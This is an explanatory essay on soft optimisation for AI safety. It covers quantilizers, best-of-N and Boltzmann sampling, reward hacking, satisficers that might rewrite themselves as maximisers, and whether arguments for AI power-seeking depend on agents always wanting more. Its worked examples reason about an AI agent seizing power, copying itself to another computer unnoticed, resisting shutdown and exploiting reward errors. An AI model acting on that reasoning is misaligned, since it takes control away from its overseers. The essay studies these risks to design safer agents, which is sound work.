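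This training might not remove Ronnie's willingness to pay for ignorance either. If trainers judge a risk by what the system knew when it acted, the system can avoid punishment by not finding out about the risk. The same problem could affect Barrington's other design, in which one module proposes actions and a second vetoes those that are too risky. Barrington expects the first module to learn that vetoed actions are worthless, but it could also learn to prefer actions whose risks the second module can't detect.

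## Quantilizers and other agents that randomise

A module that vetoes risky actions can only veto the risks it detects. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer to guard against harms that nobody has thought to list. Her paper came out in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer needs a stated utility function and a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

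The weights distinguish a quantilizer from an agent that picks at random among acceptable plans. If a search finds ten ordinary ways to make nine clips and a million bizarre ones, the random picker almost always picks a bizarre plan. A quantilizer rarely does if the bizarre plans together have much less weight than the ordinary ones.

### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans with stated utilities from 1 to 1,000, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer picks one of the top ten plans, each with probability 10%. One of the 1,000 plans also does 50 units of harm that its stated utility leaves out.

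Someone drawing from the trusted distribution would pick the harmful plan one time in 1,000, for an average harm of 0.05. The quantilizer picks it at most one time in ten, so its average harm is at most 5. A maximiser picks it every time if it is the top plan.

The same limit holds for any hidden cost that is never negative. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q and scaling up the rest multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of a, then

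Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times (here, 100 times) that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

The guarantee is only useful if serious harm is rare to begin with. If ten of the 1,000 plans were harmful, they could be the top ten, and the quantilizer would always do harm. The limit also applies to success. To succeed reliably at something a trusted person would manage one time in a million, an agent needs a q of one in a million or less. At that setting, any disaster the person would cause one time in a million could become certain. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022), a system at the safe end of this trade-off, which draws once from the actions of good people, is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to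 solve quantum chemistry.

Hidden benefits cause a different problem. Suppose 990 plans each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the top ten each have a hidden harm of 99. The trusted distribution breaks even on average, but the quantilizer picks only from the top ten, so it loses 99 every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's guarantee to hidden benefits with a known upper limit, and the extra loss in this example is the largest that the extended guarantee allows.

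Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but harms can't exceed some limit, either maximising or copying the trusted distribution gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If both benefits and harms are unlimited, only copying gives any guarantee. Every other policy picks some action more often than the trusted distribution does and another less often. If the first action had an enormous hidden harm and the second a matching benefit, the two could cancel out under the trusted distribution and still leave the agent with a huge loss. In his forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers unlimited effects the natural assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, since its consequences could spread indefinitely.

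### Worse than its own best plan

The quantilizer in the example gives up an average of 4.5 points of the stated utility, because the top ten plans average 995.5 and the best one scores 1,000. No choice of weights could do better than the best plan, because expected utility is an average, and an average can't exceed its largest member.

If every plan's result is certain, picking at random is also a dominated strategy, because the top plan always scores at least as well as the plan drawn and scores better nine times in ten.

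A trader would still struggle to exploit this agent with simple swaps. When the better option has a probability of at least q in the trusted distribution, that option fills the top fraction, so the quantilizer always chooses it. A sensible person would nearly always refuse to trade twenty clips for nineteen, so the quantilizer always refuses. By contrast, the agent that tossed a coin over every acceptable swap could be traded down from twenty clips to nine.

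Taylor's optimality result, by contrast, supports the random pick. Suppose the designer knows only that the average hidden harm under the trusted distribution is at most 0.05. In the worst case, all the harm sits in one plan, which then does 50 units of harm. If an agent picks this plan with probability p, the expected harm is 50p. To keep the expected harm at 5 or below wherever the harm lies, the agent can't give any plan a probability above 10%. Within that limit, it gets the highest average score by giving 10% to each of the top ten plans, which is what the quantilizer does. *Explained simply quantilizers* states the general theorem that, given a limit on worst-case expected harm, someone who knows only that a base policy keeps harm low on average can't do better than quantilizing.

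The designer still has to choose q. Subtracting the worst-case harm from the average score gives the result that each policy guarantees:

| Agent picks equally among | Average stated utility | Worst-case expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best plan only | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| The best 10 | 995.5 | 5 | 990.5 |
| The best 100 | 950.5 | 0.5 | 950 |
| All 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.05 | 500.45 |

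Here the best choice is q = 0.01. If the possible harm were a hundred times larger, picking among the best 100 would be better. Carey adds that if the stated utility hardly varies between plans, the agent should copy the trusted distribution, since it has little to gain by departing from it.

Adding a bonus to each action's score for resembling the trusted distribution does not replace randomising. An agent that maximises the combined score usually still chooses a single action, which could carry all the hidden harm. With 1,000 plans, the damage is at most 50. When the actions form a continuum, each has zero probability in the trusted distribution, and the possible damage has no limit.

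### Preferring the dice

The two verdicts are based on different preferences. The dominance objection assumes that the stated utility covers everything the agent should care about. Taylor's result applies when the stated utility leaves something out, and it ranks policies by their expected result in the worst case.

Under the worst-case ranking, the best plan guarantees 950 and the tenth-best guarantees 941, but a random pick from the top ten guarantees 990.5, so the agent strictly prefers the mixture to every plan in it. Economists call it deliberate randomisation when an agent chooses at random for this reason, rather than by mistake or to break a tie. Another example is Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets a treat.

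An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture of two options to each of them. If X is at least as good as Y, then by Independence, replacing Y with X in a mixture of the two never makes the mixture worse. The result is just X, so X is at least as good as the original mixture.

A maximiser that was unsure which plan was harmful would assign probabilities. If every plan were equally likely to be the harmful one, each would have an expected harm of 0.05, and the top plan would have the highest expected score, 999.95. If the maximiser suspected that very high scores were a sign of hidden harm, it might pass over the top plans and choose, say, the fortieth. It would not need to randomise in either case. The argument for a quantilizer therefore depends on the designer having no probabilities to give the machine, or not trusting the ones the machine would produce.

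The worst-case standard can also lead to a sure loss if the agent applies it again after the draw. Suppose the draw selects the seventh-best plan, which scores 994. In the worst case that plan yields 944, while a fresh draw guarantees 990.5. The agent would pay a trader one unit to draw again, whichever plan came up first. It would then have the same chance of each plan as before the first draw, but one unit less. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this loss by acting on its first draw, as a resolute agent would.

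An expected-utility maximiser would sometimes choose to randomise too. Suppose an enemy learns how the agent chooses, but not the random outcome, and uses that knowledge to decide which plan to make harmful. If the agent always took the top-ranked plan, the enemy would make that one harmful. Committing to a random choice changes which plans are likely to be harmful, so it isn't just a mixture of fixed gambles, and preferring it doesn't violate Independence. An oversight in a utility function normally doesn't change in response to the agent's policy, although a hostile person who feeds the system bad plans might adapt to it.

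An agent can also choose at random where its preferences have gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, so that they won't resist shutdown. Such an agent has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so it can choose between the two at random. The randomness is useful as evidence that the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep itself running, not as a guard against errors in the score.

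### Three draws instead of one

The factor of 1/q applies to a single draw. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a stock-trading example shows why.

Suppose a cautious trader takes a large risky position on one day in ten, choosing independently each day, and the market crashes if and only if someone takes such a position three days running. Over any three days, the trader causes a crash with probability 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Now suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses the trader's habits as its trusted distribution and draws afresh every morning. If the risky position has the highest stated utility, it makes up the whole top tenth, so the quantilizer takes it every day and the crash is certain. Each draw multiplies the probability of taking the risky position by ten, so three draws multiply the probability of a crash by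 1,000. With ten draws, the factor could be as high as ten billion.

The agent could instead rank complete three-day plans and draw once from the top tenth. The probability of a crash would then be at most ten times the trader's, or 1%. But this agent is less selective than the daily quantilizer. To favour the best three-day plans as strongly, it would need q = 0.001, which brings back the factor of 1,000. Drawing once lets the designer set the total risk directly, and that risk doesn't grow with the number of steps. But the agent needs a trusted distribution over whole policies, which is hard to obtain for a long task.

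Daily draws are less dangerous when harms simply add up. If each day's harm depends only on that day's action, and today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, each day's expected harm is at most ten times the trader's, and so is the total. The factors of ten multiply when the harm depends on a combination of actions that are each fairly common. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilising agents that interact with an environment over many steps, using a threshold that the designer fixes in advance. It leaves open when an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns.

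### Weighting plans by their scores

A language model can approximate a quantilizer through best-of-N sampling, which means producing N answers and returning the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, provided that the model's ordinary answers are the trusted distribution. However, it selects less strictly. In the example with 1,000 plans, it returns a plan from outside the top ten about 37% of the time, while the quantilizer never does.

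Boltzmann choice, which takes its name from a formula in physics, makes an action more likely the higher its score. In the form that *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses to analyse reward errors, the probability of x is

p(x) = (1/Z) × π(x) × exp(R(x)/β),

where π(x) is the probability of x under a reference model, R(x) is its score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β makes the agent nearly a maximiser, and a large one keeps it close to the reference model. If two options are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, divided by β. An error in the score therefore goes straight into the exponent.

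Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. One is flawed and scores 10, and the scores of the other 999 are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Chance of picking the flawed plan |
|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 0.1% |
| Best of 100 draws | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 1 | 93% |
| Maximiser | 100% |

Raising β to 10 would cut the Boltzmann figure to about 0.3%, but a flawed plan with a score of 100 would bring it back above 90%. The quantilizer's 10% limit holds no matter how large the error is, because a quantilizer uses the scores only to rank the plans.

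Replacing each plan's score with its rank gives Boltzmann choice a similar limit. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on rewards of this kind, where an answer's reward is the share of the reference model's answers it beats. Training makes only the top 23% of samples more likely when β = 0.1, the top 5% when β = 0.01, and the top 1% when β = 0.001. The formula implies that no answer's probability can then rise by a factor of much more than 1/β, so β limits the choice in nearly the same way as q. With β = 0.01, the flawed plan above has about a 9.5% chance of being chosen.

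Boltzmann choice also amounts to a preference for mixing. It maximises the expected score minus β times a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the agent's choices, of the logarithm of the factor by which the agent has changed each choice's probability. Given two options with equal scores and equal reference probabilities, tossing a coin carries no penalty, while settling on either one carries a penalty of about 0.69β, so the agent would give up almost that much in score to keep tossing the coin.

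Developers commonly use this penalty when they train language models on human feedback. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when an agent makes a rare disaster much more likely. For example, an agent might copy the reference model 95% of the time and otherwise take one particular action that the reference model would take once in a billion tries. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.84, compared with 4.6 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Yet it would be 50 million times more likely than the reference model to take that action, while the quantilizer would be at most 100 times more likely.

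### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what he wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being further to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

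Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them each time. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments are a weak test of the theory, because the networks only approximated true quantilizers and Carey ran five training seeds. They suggest that much of the safety came from imitating people, and that selection added a benefit in one task out of three.

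Recent work on soft optimisation mostly modifies best-of-N sampling. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with Boltzmann probabilities that favour higher scores. Always taking the top-scoring candidate risks choosing one that the scorer overrated. In a toy example, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a well-chosen temperature reduces this risk while keeping a competitive balance between true reward and drift.

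*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the method on models that control robots from images and instructions. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. With 75 candidates, well-chosen soft settings raised that by about eight or nine points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. No single setting was best on both safe completion and violations for every type of scoring error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

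The recurring difficulty is choosing how hard to optimise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that making a quantilizer optimise harder seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where trusted distributions would come from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma for drift penalties, where a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy that may be poor and a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) sets its equivalent parameter by checking a small number of samples against a trusted score. That helps with errors common enough to appear in a small sample, but a one-in-a-million disaster almost never will. A reply in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought still lists how to train a quantilizer as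 an open problem.

The trusted distribution also has to be sensible, because the power-seeking theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) cover quantilizers as well as maximisers.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on drift with rewards that are bounded and flatten out at high values, because neither is enough alone. Capping utility also makes it easier to choose q for a quantilizer. Suppose 20% of the trusted plans yield at least nine clips. If every extra clip counts, a smaller q may always raise the score. Under the capped utility, an agent that draws from the whole 20% already gets the highest possible score, and its expected hidden harm is at most five times that of the trusted distribution. Reducing q to 0.01 would raise that limit to 100 times without improving the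 score.

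## Whether a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximiser

A limit built into an agent's choice rule works only while the agent keeps that rule, and an agent that can edit its own code could drop it. Armstrong argued in 2011 that a self-improving satisficer may well do so.

### Armstrong's inequality

Let U be the quantity the agent cares about, such as the number of paperclips. Armstrong claimed that, in general,

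E[U if an agent maximising U exists] ≥ E[U if an agent satisficing U exists].

A maximiser gets more U on average than a satisficer, because it always makes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is a world where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that meets its target. It could carry out that strategy, or it could turn itself into a maximiser, which would use the same strategy or a better one. If rewriting itself is simple, the second option is less work. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless programmers find a very reliable way to prevent this kind of rewriting.

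The inequality shows that if carrying on meets the satisficer's target, becoming a maximiser meets it too. This makes the rewrite acceptable to the satisficer, but doesn't show that the satisficer will choose it. A threshold agent that needs nine clips and already expects ten gains nothing by its own standard from expecting more. The rewrite is only one of many plans it would accept, so whether it rewrites itself depends on how it chooses among them. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, it will rewrite itself only if it finds a plan that includes the rewrite first. If it picks at random, the danger depends on what share of the acceptable plans include a rewrite.

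Banning the agent from changing its own code wouldn't be enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the satisficer could build a separate maximiser, or a clip-making machine that copies itself and is very dangerous even though it doesn't maximise anything.

### Sally on the game show

Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally needs an expected nine clips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she can take nine clips or turn them down and get ten.

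Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will take the nine clips, because nine is enough. As a satisficer she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

Armstrong added the example to his post as a case where becoming a maximiser is the only good strategy. But several other changes would serve Sally equally well:

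| What Sally does before the toss | Prize if she wins | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as she is | 9 | 8.5 |
| Becomes a maximiser | 10 | 9 |
| Raises her target to ten | 10 | 9 |
| Adopts a utility capped at ten clips | 10 | 9 |
| Commits herself to refusing the nine | 10 | 9 |

The losing prize matters too. If it were nine clips, Sally would average nine without changing anything.

Sally gets into trouble because she applies the threshold again after the toss, as happens in the pump that exploits a tie-breaker. Armstrong noted that a satisficer that chose its whole plan in advance would turn down the nine clips without rewriting itself, and he took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway. It has to in this show, because nine is both Sally's target and the best average she can get. With a target of 8.75, she could commit to refusing the nine clips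 only half the time.

Armstrong's better argument is that an agent might become a maximiser as a precaution if it can't foresee every case in which its rule will fail. For example, a target of ten solves Sally's problem on this show, but it might fail on the next one.

### Keeping a ceiling

If the limit is inside the utility function, Armstrong's inequality gives the agent a reason to keep it. When U is min(x, 9), no successor scores higher on U than one that maximises U.

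If the agent expected the earlier choice between nine certain clips and a 10% chance of 1,000, it would lose by removing its cap, because an uncapped successor would take the gamble. If it expected only a choice between nine certain clips and twenty certain clips, it would lose nothing, because the successor would take the twenty, which the capped agent values the same as nine. The capped agent therefore never gains from the change itself, and it loses whenever the successor would gamble away clips that the capped agent needs.

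### An undefined agent and a doubly bounded one

In 2015, Armstrong wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined, not that they want to become maximisers. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes a clip. It could press the button, rewrite itself as a machine that does nothing else, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. It could even become a maximiser of almost any quantity v, because if pressing the button doesn't suit a v-maximiser, it suits an agent that maximises −v.

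One commenter asked why the agent would do any of these things if it gained no utility from them. The rule requires only that the plan meet the target, not that the agent gain anything. A designer who wants the plan with the least effort or impact has to specify that. The example also weakens the 2011 argument, since pressing a button is easier than rewriting oneself.

Armstrong returned to the question in 2017 with *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, which describes a "doubly bounded satisficer" that tries to keep the expected value of U between a lower and an upper bound. In general it won't turn itself into a maximiser of U, because that could push the expected value above the upper bound. SatisfIA's planners are protected in the same way because they aim for an exact average.

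We can adapt Armstrong's example to clips. The agent will see two offers, each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 12, and must take one. Picking at random gives an average of 6, and always taking the larger offer gives 8. If the agent has narrow bounds around 6, it can pick at random. If the bounds are around 8, it can behave exactly like a maximiser. If they are around 6.25, it can take the larger offer when both are above 6 and otherwise pick at random. Armstrong notes that a policy of this last kind doesn't correspond to maximising any natural utility function.

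However, an upper bound on the average creates a new way to exploit the agent. Suppose it wants an expected number of clips between 8 and 11, and has a half chance of 20 clips and a half chance of none. The average is 10, which satisfies it. If it wins the 20, a trader will offer to swap them for 9, and it will accept because 20 is then too many. Foreseeing that the swap would lower its average to 4.5, the agent pays the trader a small fee to stay away, although it could have kept its original gamble for free by refusing the swap. The threshold agent reverses a preference in this way only if it has a tie-breaker.

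The doubly bounded agent can avoid the fee by rewriting itself before the draw so that it will refuse the swap. Armstrong argues more generally that if an agent can modify itself before it learns something, the information can't hurt it, because it can become an agent that ignores the information. If it can't modify itself, it may prefer not to know.

### Three ways to repair a threshold rule

An agent might also rewrite itself because it is exploitable. In the earlier money pump, the threshold agent with the tie-breaker "spend less money" faced a fifty-fifty draw between eight clips and twenty. It paid 10 cents to keep away a trader who would have offered it nine clips for $1 if the draw gave it eight.

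Three different utility functions would stop this loss: the number of clips, the capped utility and the step utility, each minus 0.01 for every dollar spent. After drawing eight clips, each of the three resulting agents gains 0.99 by buying the nine, so none of them has a reason to keep the trader away. They differ in other choices:

| Repaired utility | Pays to keep the trader away | Nine clips, or a 10% chance of 1,000 | Eight clips, or a 10% chance of nine |
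|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | no | takes the chance | takes the eight |
| Capped at nine | no | takes the nine | takes the eight |
| Step at nine | no | takes the nine | takes the chance |

All three satisfy the four axioms, so requiring coherence doesn't determine which one to choose. A designer who made the repair could choose the capped utility and keep the limited goal.

If the agent makes the repair, it will judge each successor by its present preferences, and before the draw it wouldn't want any of these three. Each would buy the nine clips after drawing eight, and so spend an average of 50 cents. The threshold agent would rather go on paying 10 cents, because its average is already high enough. It would most like a successor that refuses both offers and spends nothing, but it can achieve that by committing itself to a plan. When clips are short, however, the agent ranks successors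 by how many clips they would make on average, and the uncapped one does at least as well as any other. The result of the repair could therefore depend on whether the agent was below its target when it made the repair.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a similar drawback for an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training its own successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the system has to leave out one of its own preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, and the original system, which prefers C, will regard this as paying to make things worse. Bales assumes that the original system cares about what happens regardless of which system brings it about.

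### Is there a reason to repair anything?

Grace questions whether incoherent agents have any reason to become more coherent rather than less. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2, and will trade in either direction at both prices. It would consider it fair to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar, and also to buy one for $1 and sell it for $2, gaining a dollar. If a series of fair trades is itself fair, the agent is implicitly indifferent between having more money and having less. It can then justify making its preferences less coherent as easily as it can justify reforming them.

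Grace acknowledged that slightly incoherent people don't think they are indifferent between everything, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. The puzzle is also weaker for the threshold agent, which always prefers to spend less when two plans tie on clips. It therefore has a reason to stop paying the 10 cents, but it can do that by refusing both offers, without becoming coherent everywhere else.

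Bales doubts that AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, and gives more weight to developers' efforts and the selection of capable systems. But he also thinks being unexploitable is less beneficial than it looks. Like Grace, he points out that the situations that expose a flaw may never arise. For example, to exploit a flaw in a system's preferences about a rare mineral, someone would need access to the mineral. Even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can be exploited through fraud, threats or by someone with better information. A developer worried about losses on the stock market might do better to improve the system's understanding of finance than to correct its preferences.

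Company boards show that successful organisations can tolerate circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide by majority vote, the board's preferences are circular even though no member's are. Many boards vote this way despite strong commercial pressure. Bales admits that this evidence is only suggestive, and that AI systems might be easier to exploit than people if an adversary could obtain their source code.

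He concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. This gives a satisficer that trades a reason to fix how it responds to a series of offers, but not a reason to want more than nine clips.

### Who survives in a market

In markets, exploitable agents can meet people who want their money. Economists such as Milton Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that don't behave as if they were maximising profits. Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined a similar argument about investors in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They prove that if nobody can gain without someone else losing, only beliefs and discount factors determine which consumers survive. A discount factor measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.95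 values a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now.

Blume and Easley's draft *The Market Organism* (2006) contains a simple version. Traders live for ever, share a limited supply of one good, and can bet on every possible event. Each has a survival index,

log(discount factor) − distance of the trader's beliefs from the truth,

where the distance is a KL divergence. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

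Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin. One knows it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her index is about −0.051. Another believes heads has a 60% chance but has a discount factor of 0.98, so his index is about −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040. She vanishes even though her beliefs are correct, because he is more patient.

The utility function doesn't appear in the index, so a ceiling on utility needn't be a disadvantage. But the theorem assumes that utility always rises with consumption, rises more slowly as consumption grows, and is infinitely steep at zero. The function √x/(√x + 3) meets these conditions and never reaches 1. The capped utility min(x, 9) stops rising at nine, so the theorem doesn't cover it. An agent with that utility has no reason to build up more wealth than it needs to keep consuming nine units, and might end up with a small share of the market. It would still count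 as a survivor if it kept consuming nine units in every period. *Market selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2017) likewise distinguishes between surviving and having a lasting effect on prices.

Blume and Easley note that these results may fail if the total supply grows too quickly. They can also fail if traders can't bet on every event, and then the utility function can matter for survival. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) gives an example in which overoptimistic traders push up the price of assets. Traders with correct beliefs respond by saving less, which is the best choice for them, and they vanish as a result.

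Wanting as much as possible can be a disadvantage too. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If it maximises expected wealth, it stakes everything on heads each time and has a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten flips. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, stakes 20% of the agent's wealth each time. Blume and Easley find that in a market where traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing, the rule with the highest growth rate comes to dominate the market. A trader with logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound, can follow that rule, but rational traders with other utility functions can lose to irrational ones.

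Firms face a similar problem. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out all its earnings above a certain level, so it will almost surely meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving indefinitely. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms are varied enough, nearly all the firms that survive for a long time will not have maximised profits.

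## Whether arguments for AI power-seeking assume that more is always better

Blume and Easley's survival theorem does not cover the capped utility because it assumes that extra consumption always adds utility. Arguments for AI power-seeking often rely on this assumption, called non-satiation, without stating it. In the typical argument, the threat of wasting resources first makes agents coherent, and coherent agents then gather resources and power. An agent that wants only nine paperclips may be an exception to both steps.

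### What the trader has to take

AI Impacts illustrates money pumps with an agent that has circular preferences among apples, pears and quinces and prefers any fruit to none. The money it pays for swaps matters because the agent could have spent it on fruit, and the agent wants all the fruit "by assumption".

If an agent doesn't always prefer more, losing money to a money pump can be harmless. Suppose the agent wants at most nine pieces of fruit, each piece costs $1, and it has $1,000. It can lose $991 in circular trades and still buy all nine pieces.

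Yudkowsky's money pump for the Allais choices takes pennies from its victim, so it too works only on someone who would rather keep them. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to care about such losses is that more resources help with almost any goal, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper. An agent that loses money is then less able to get what it wants. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that has already reached its goal and is certain of keeping what it has.

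### Afriat's theorem

Economists faced a similar problem when they asked which records of purchases could come from someone maximising a utility function. With no restriction on the function, every record could, because a shopper who values all bundles of goods equally maximises utility whatever they buy.

The economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem therefore requires non-satiation. A purchase shows that the shopper liked the chosen bundle at least as much as any other they could have afforded. If another bundle was cheaper, a non-satiated shopper must have strictly preferred the one they chose, because they could have bought the cheaper one and something extra. Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some non-satiated utility function exactly when these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

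Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple record that fails this test:

| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | (1, 2) | $5 | $4 |
| $2 and $1 | (2, 1) | $5 | $4 |

Each time, the shopper pays $5 for one bundle when the other costs $4. A trader can sell the shopper the bundle they want and buy the other for $4, making $1 each time and ending with the same stock of goods.

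A capped utility function fits this record, though no non-satiated one does. If the shopper wants only one unit of each good, both bundles give the highest possible utility, so both purchases are optimal and the shopper had no use for the $2 the trader took.

The ceiling no longer helps if the shopper also cares about money. Suppose the shopper tries to maximise U(bundle) minus the money spent. Switching bundles would have improved the first result by U(2, 1) − U(1, 2) + 1 and the second by U(1, 2) − U(2, 1) + 1. The utilities cancel when these gains are added, so the shopper wasted at least $2 in total, whatever U is. Lanier and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the most a trader could extract equals the least the shopper can have wasted under any continuous, concave and strictly increasing U. They note that other economists interpret this waste as a measure of satisficing.

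A money pump requires something that the agent always minds losing, but the agent needn't always want more clips. For example, a designer may make a capped agent care about saving resources or effort so that it doesn't check its clips forever. With that addition, the threshold agent can be money-pumped, but the capped maximiser can't.

### Spare clips

An agent that already has nine clips may also want more as insurance. Suppose each clip has a 10% chance of breaking, independently of the others, and the agent needs nine intact clips. Under the step utility, its expected utility is its chance of having them:

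| Clips held | Chance that at least nine survive | Gain from one more clip |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 38.7% | 34.9 percentage points |
| 10 | 73.6% | 17.4 |
| 12 | 97.4% | 1.9 |
| 15 | 99.97% | 0.025 |
| 20 | 99.999994% | 0.000005 |

Every extra clip helps, so this agent behaves as if it were non-satiated even though its utility has a ceiling it can reach. It treats money, computing power and guards for the clips the same way. A trader who takes the agent's twentieth clip leaves it worse off, but only slightly.

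The strongest reason to doubt that a ceiling makes an agent safe is that the agent may keep gathering resources to make success more certain. With a 99% chance of success, it may gather resources to reach 99.9%, and then gather more, just as Armstrong's agent keeps recounting its paperclips.

### What a failed seizure of power costs

The same agent has a strong reason to avoid risky ways of gaining power. Let p be its current chance of success, r its chance after a successful seizure of power, and f its chance after a failed one. If the seizure succeeds with probability s, the agent's overall chance of success is s × r + (1 − s) × f. When r is greater than f, this is better than p only if

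s > (p − f) / (r − f).

If the agent already has a 99% chance of nine clips, a seizure that would make nine clips certain if it succeeded and leave the agent with nothing if it failed is worth attempting only if it has more than a 99% chance of working. The next table assumes that success raises the agent's chance of nine clips only to 99.9%.

| Chance of nine clips now | Chance after a failed seizure | The seizure must succeed with a probability above |
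|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.01% |

An agent that values each extra clip as much as the last is far more willing to take risks. If it could make a billion clips by seizing power and expects to make nine otherwise, it will try to seize power even if its chance of success is only one in a hundred million.

A ceiling therefore discourages gambles that endanger what the agent already expects to get. It does not discourage attempts that would leave the agent no worse off if they failed, such as copying itself to another computer when nobody would notice. It also gives little protection when the agent is likely to fail at its ordinary task, because the agent then has little to lose. A designer who relies on a ceiling should make the permitted way of reaching it easy and reliable.

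### Counting goals in Pac-Man

These calculations concern one goal at a time, whereas Turner and Tadepalli ask how an agent would behave across many goals. In their Pac-Man example, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power because it leaves more outcomes available.

They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order. A maximiser takes the best outcome, while their satisficer picks at random among those with a utility of at least 3.

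| Cherry | Apple | Death | Maximiser | Satisficer's chance of staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | lives | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | lives | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | lives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | lives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | dies | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | dies | 50% |

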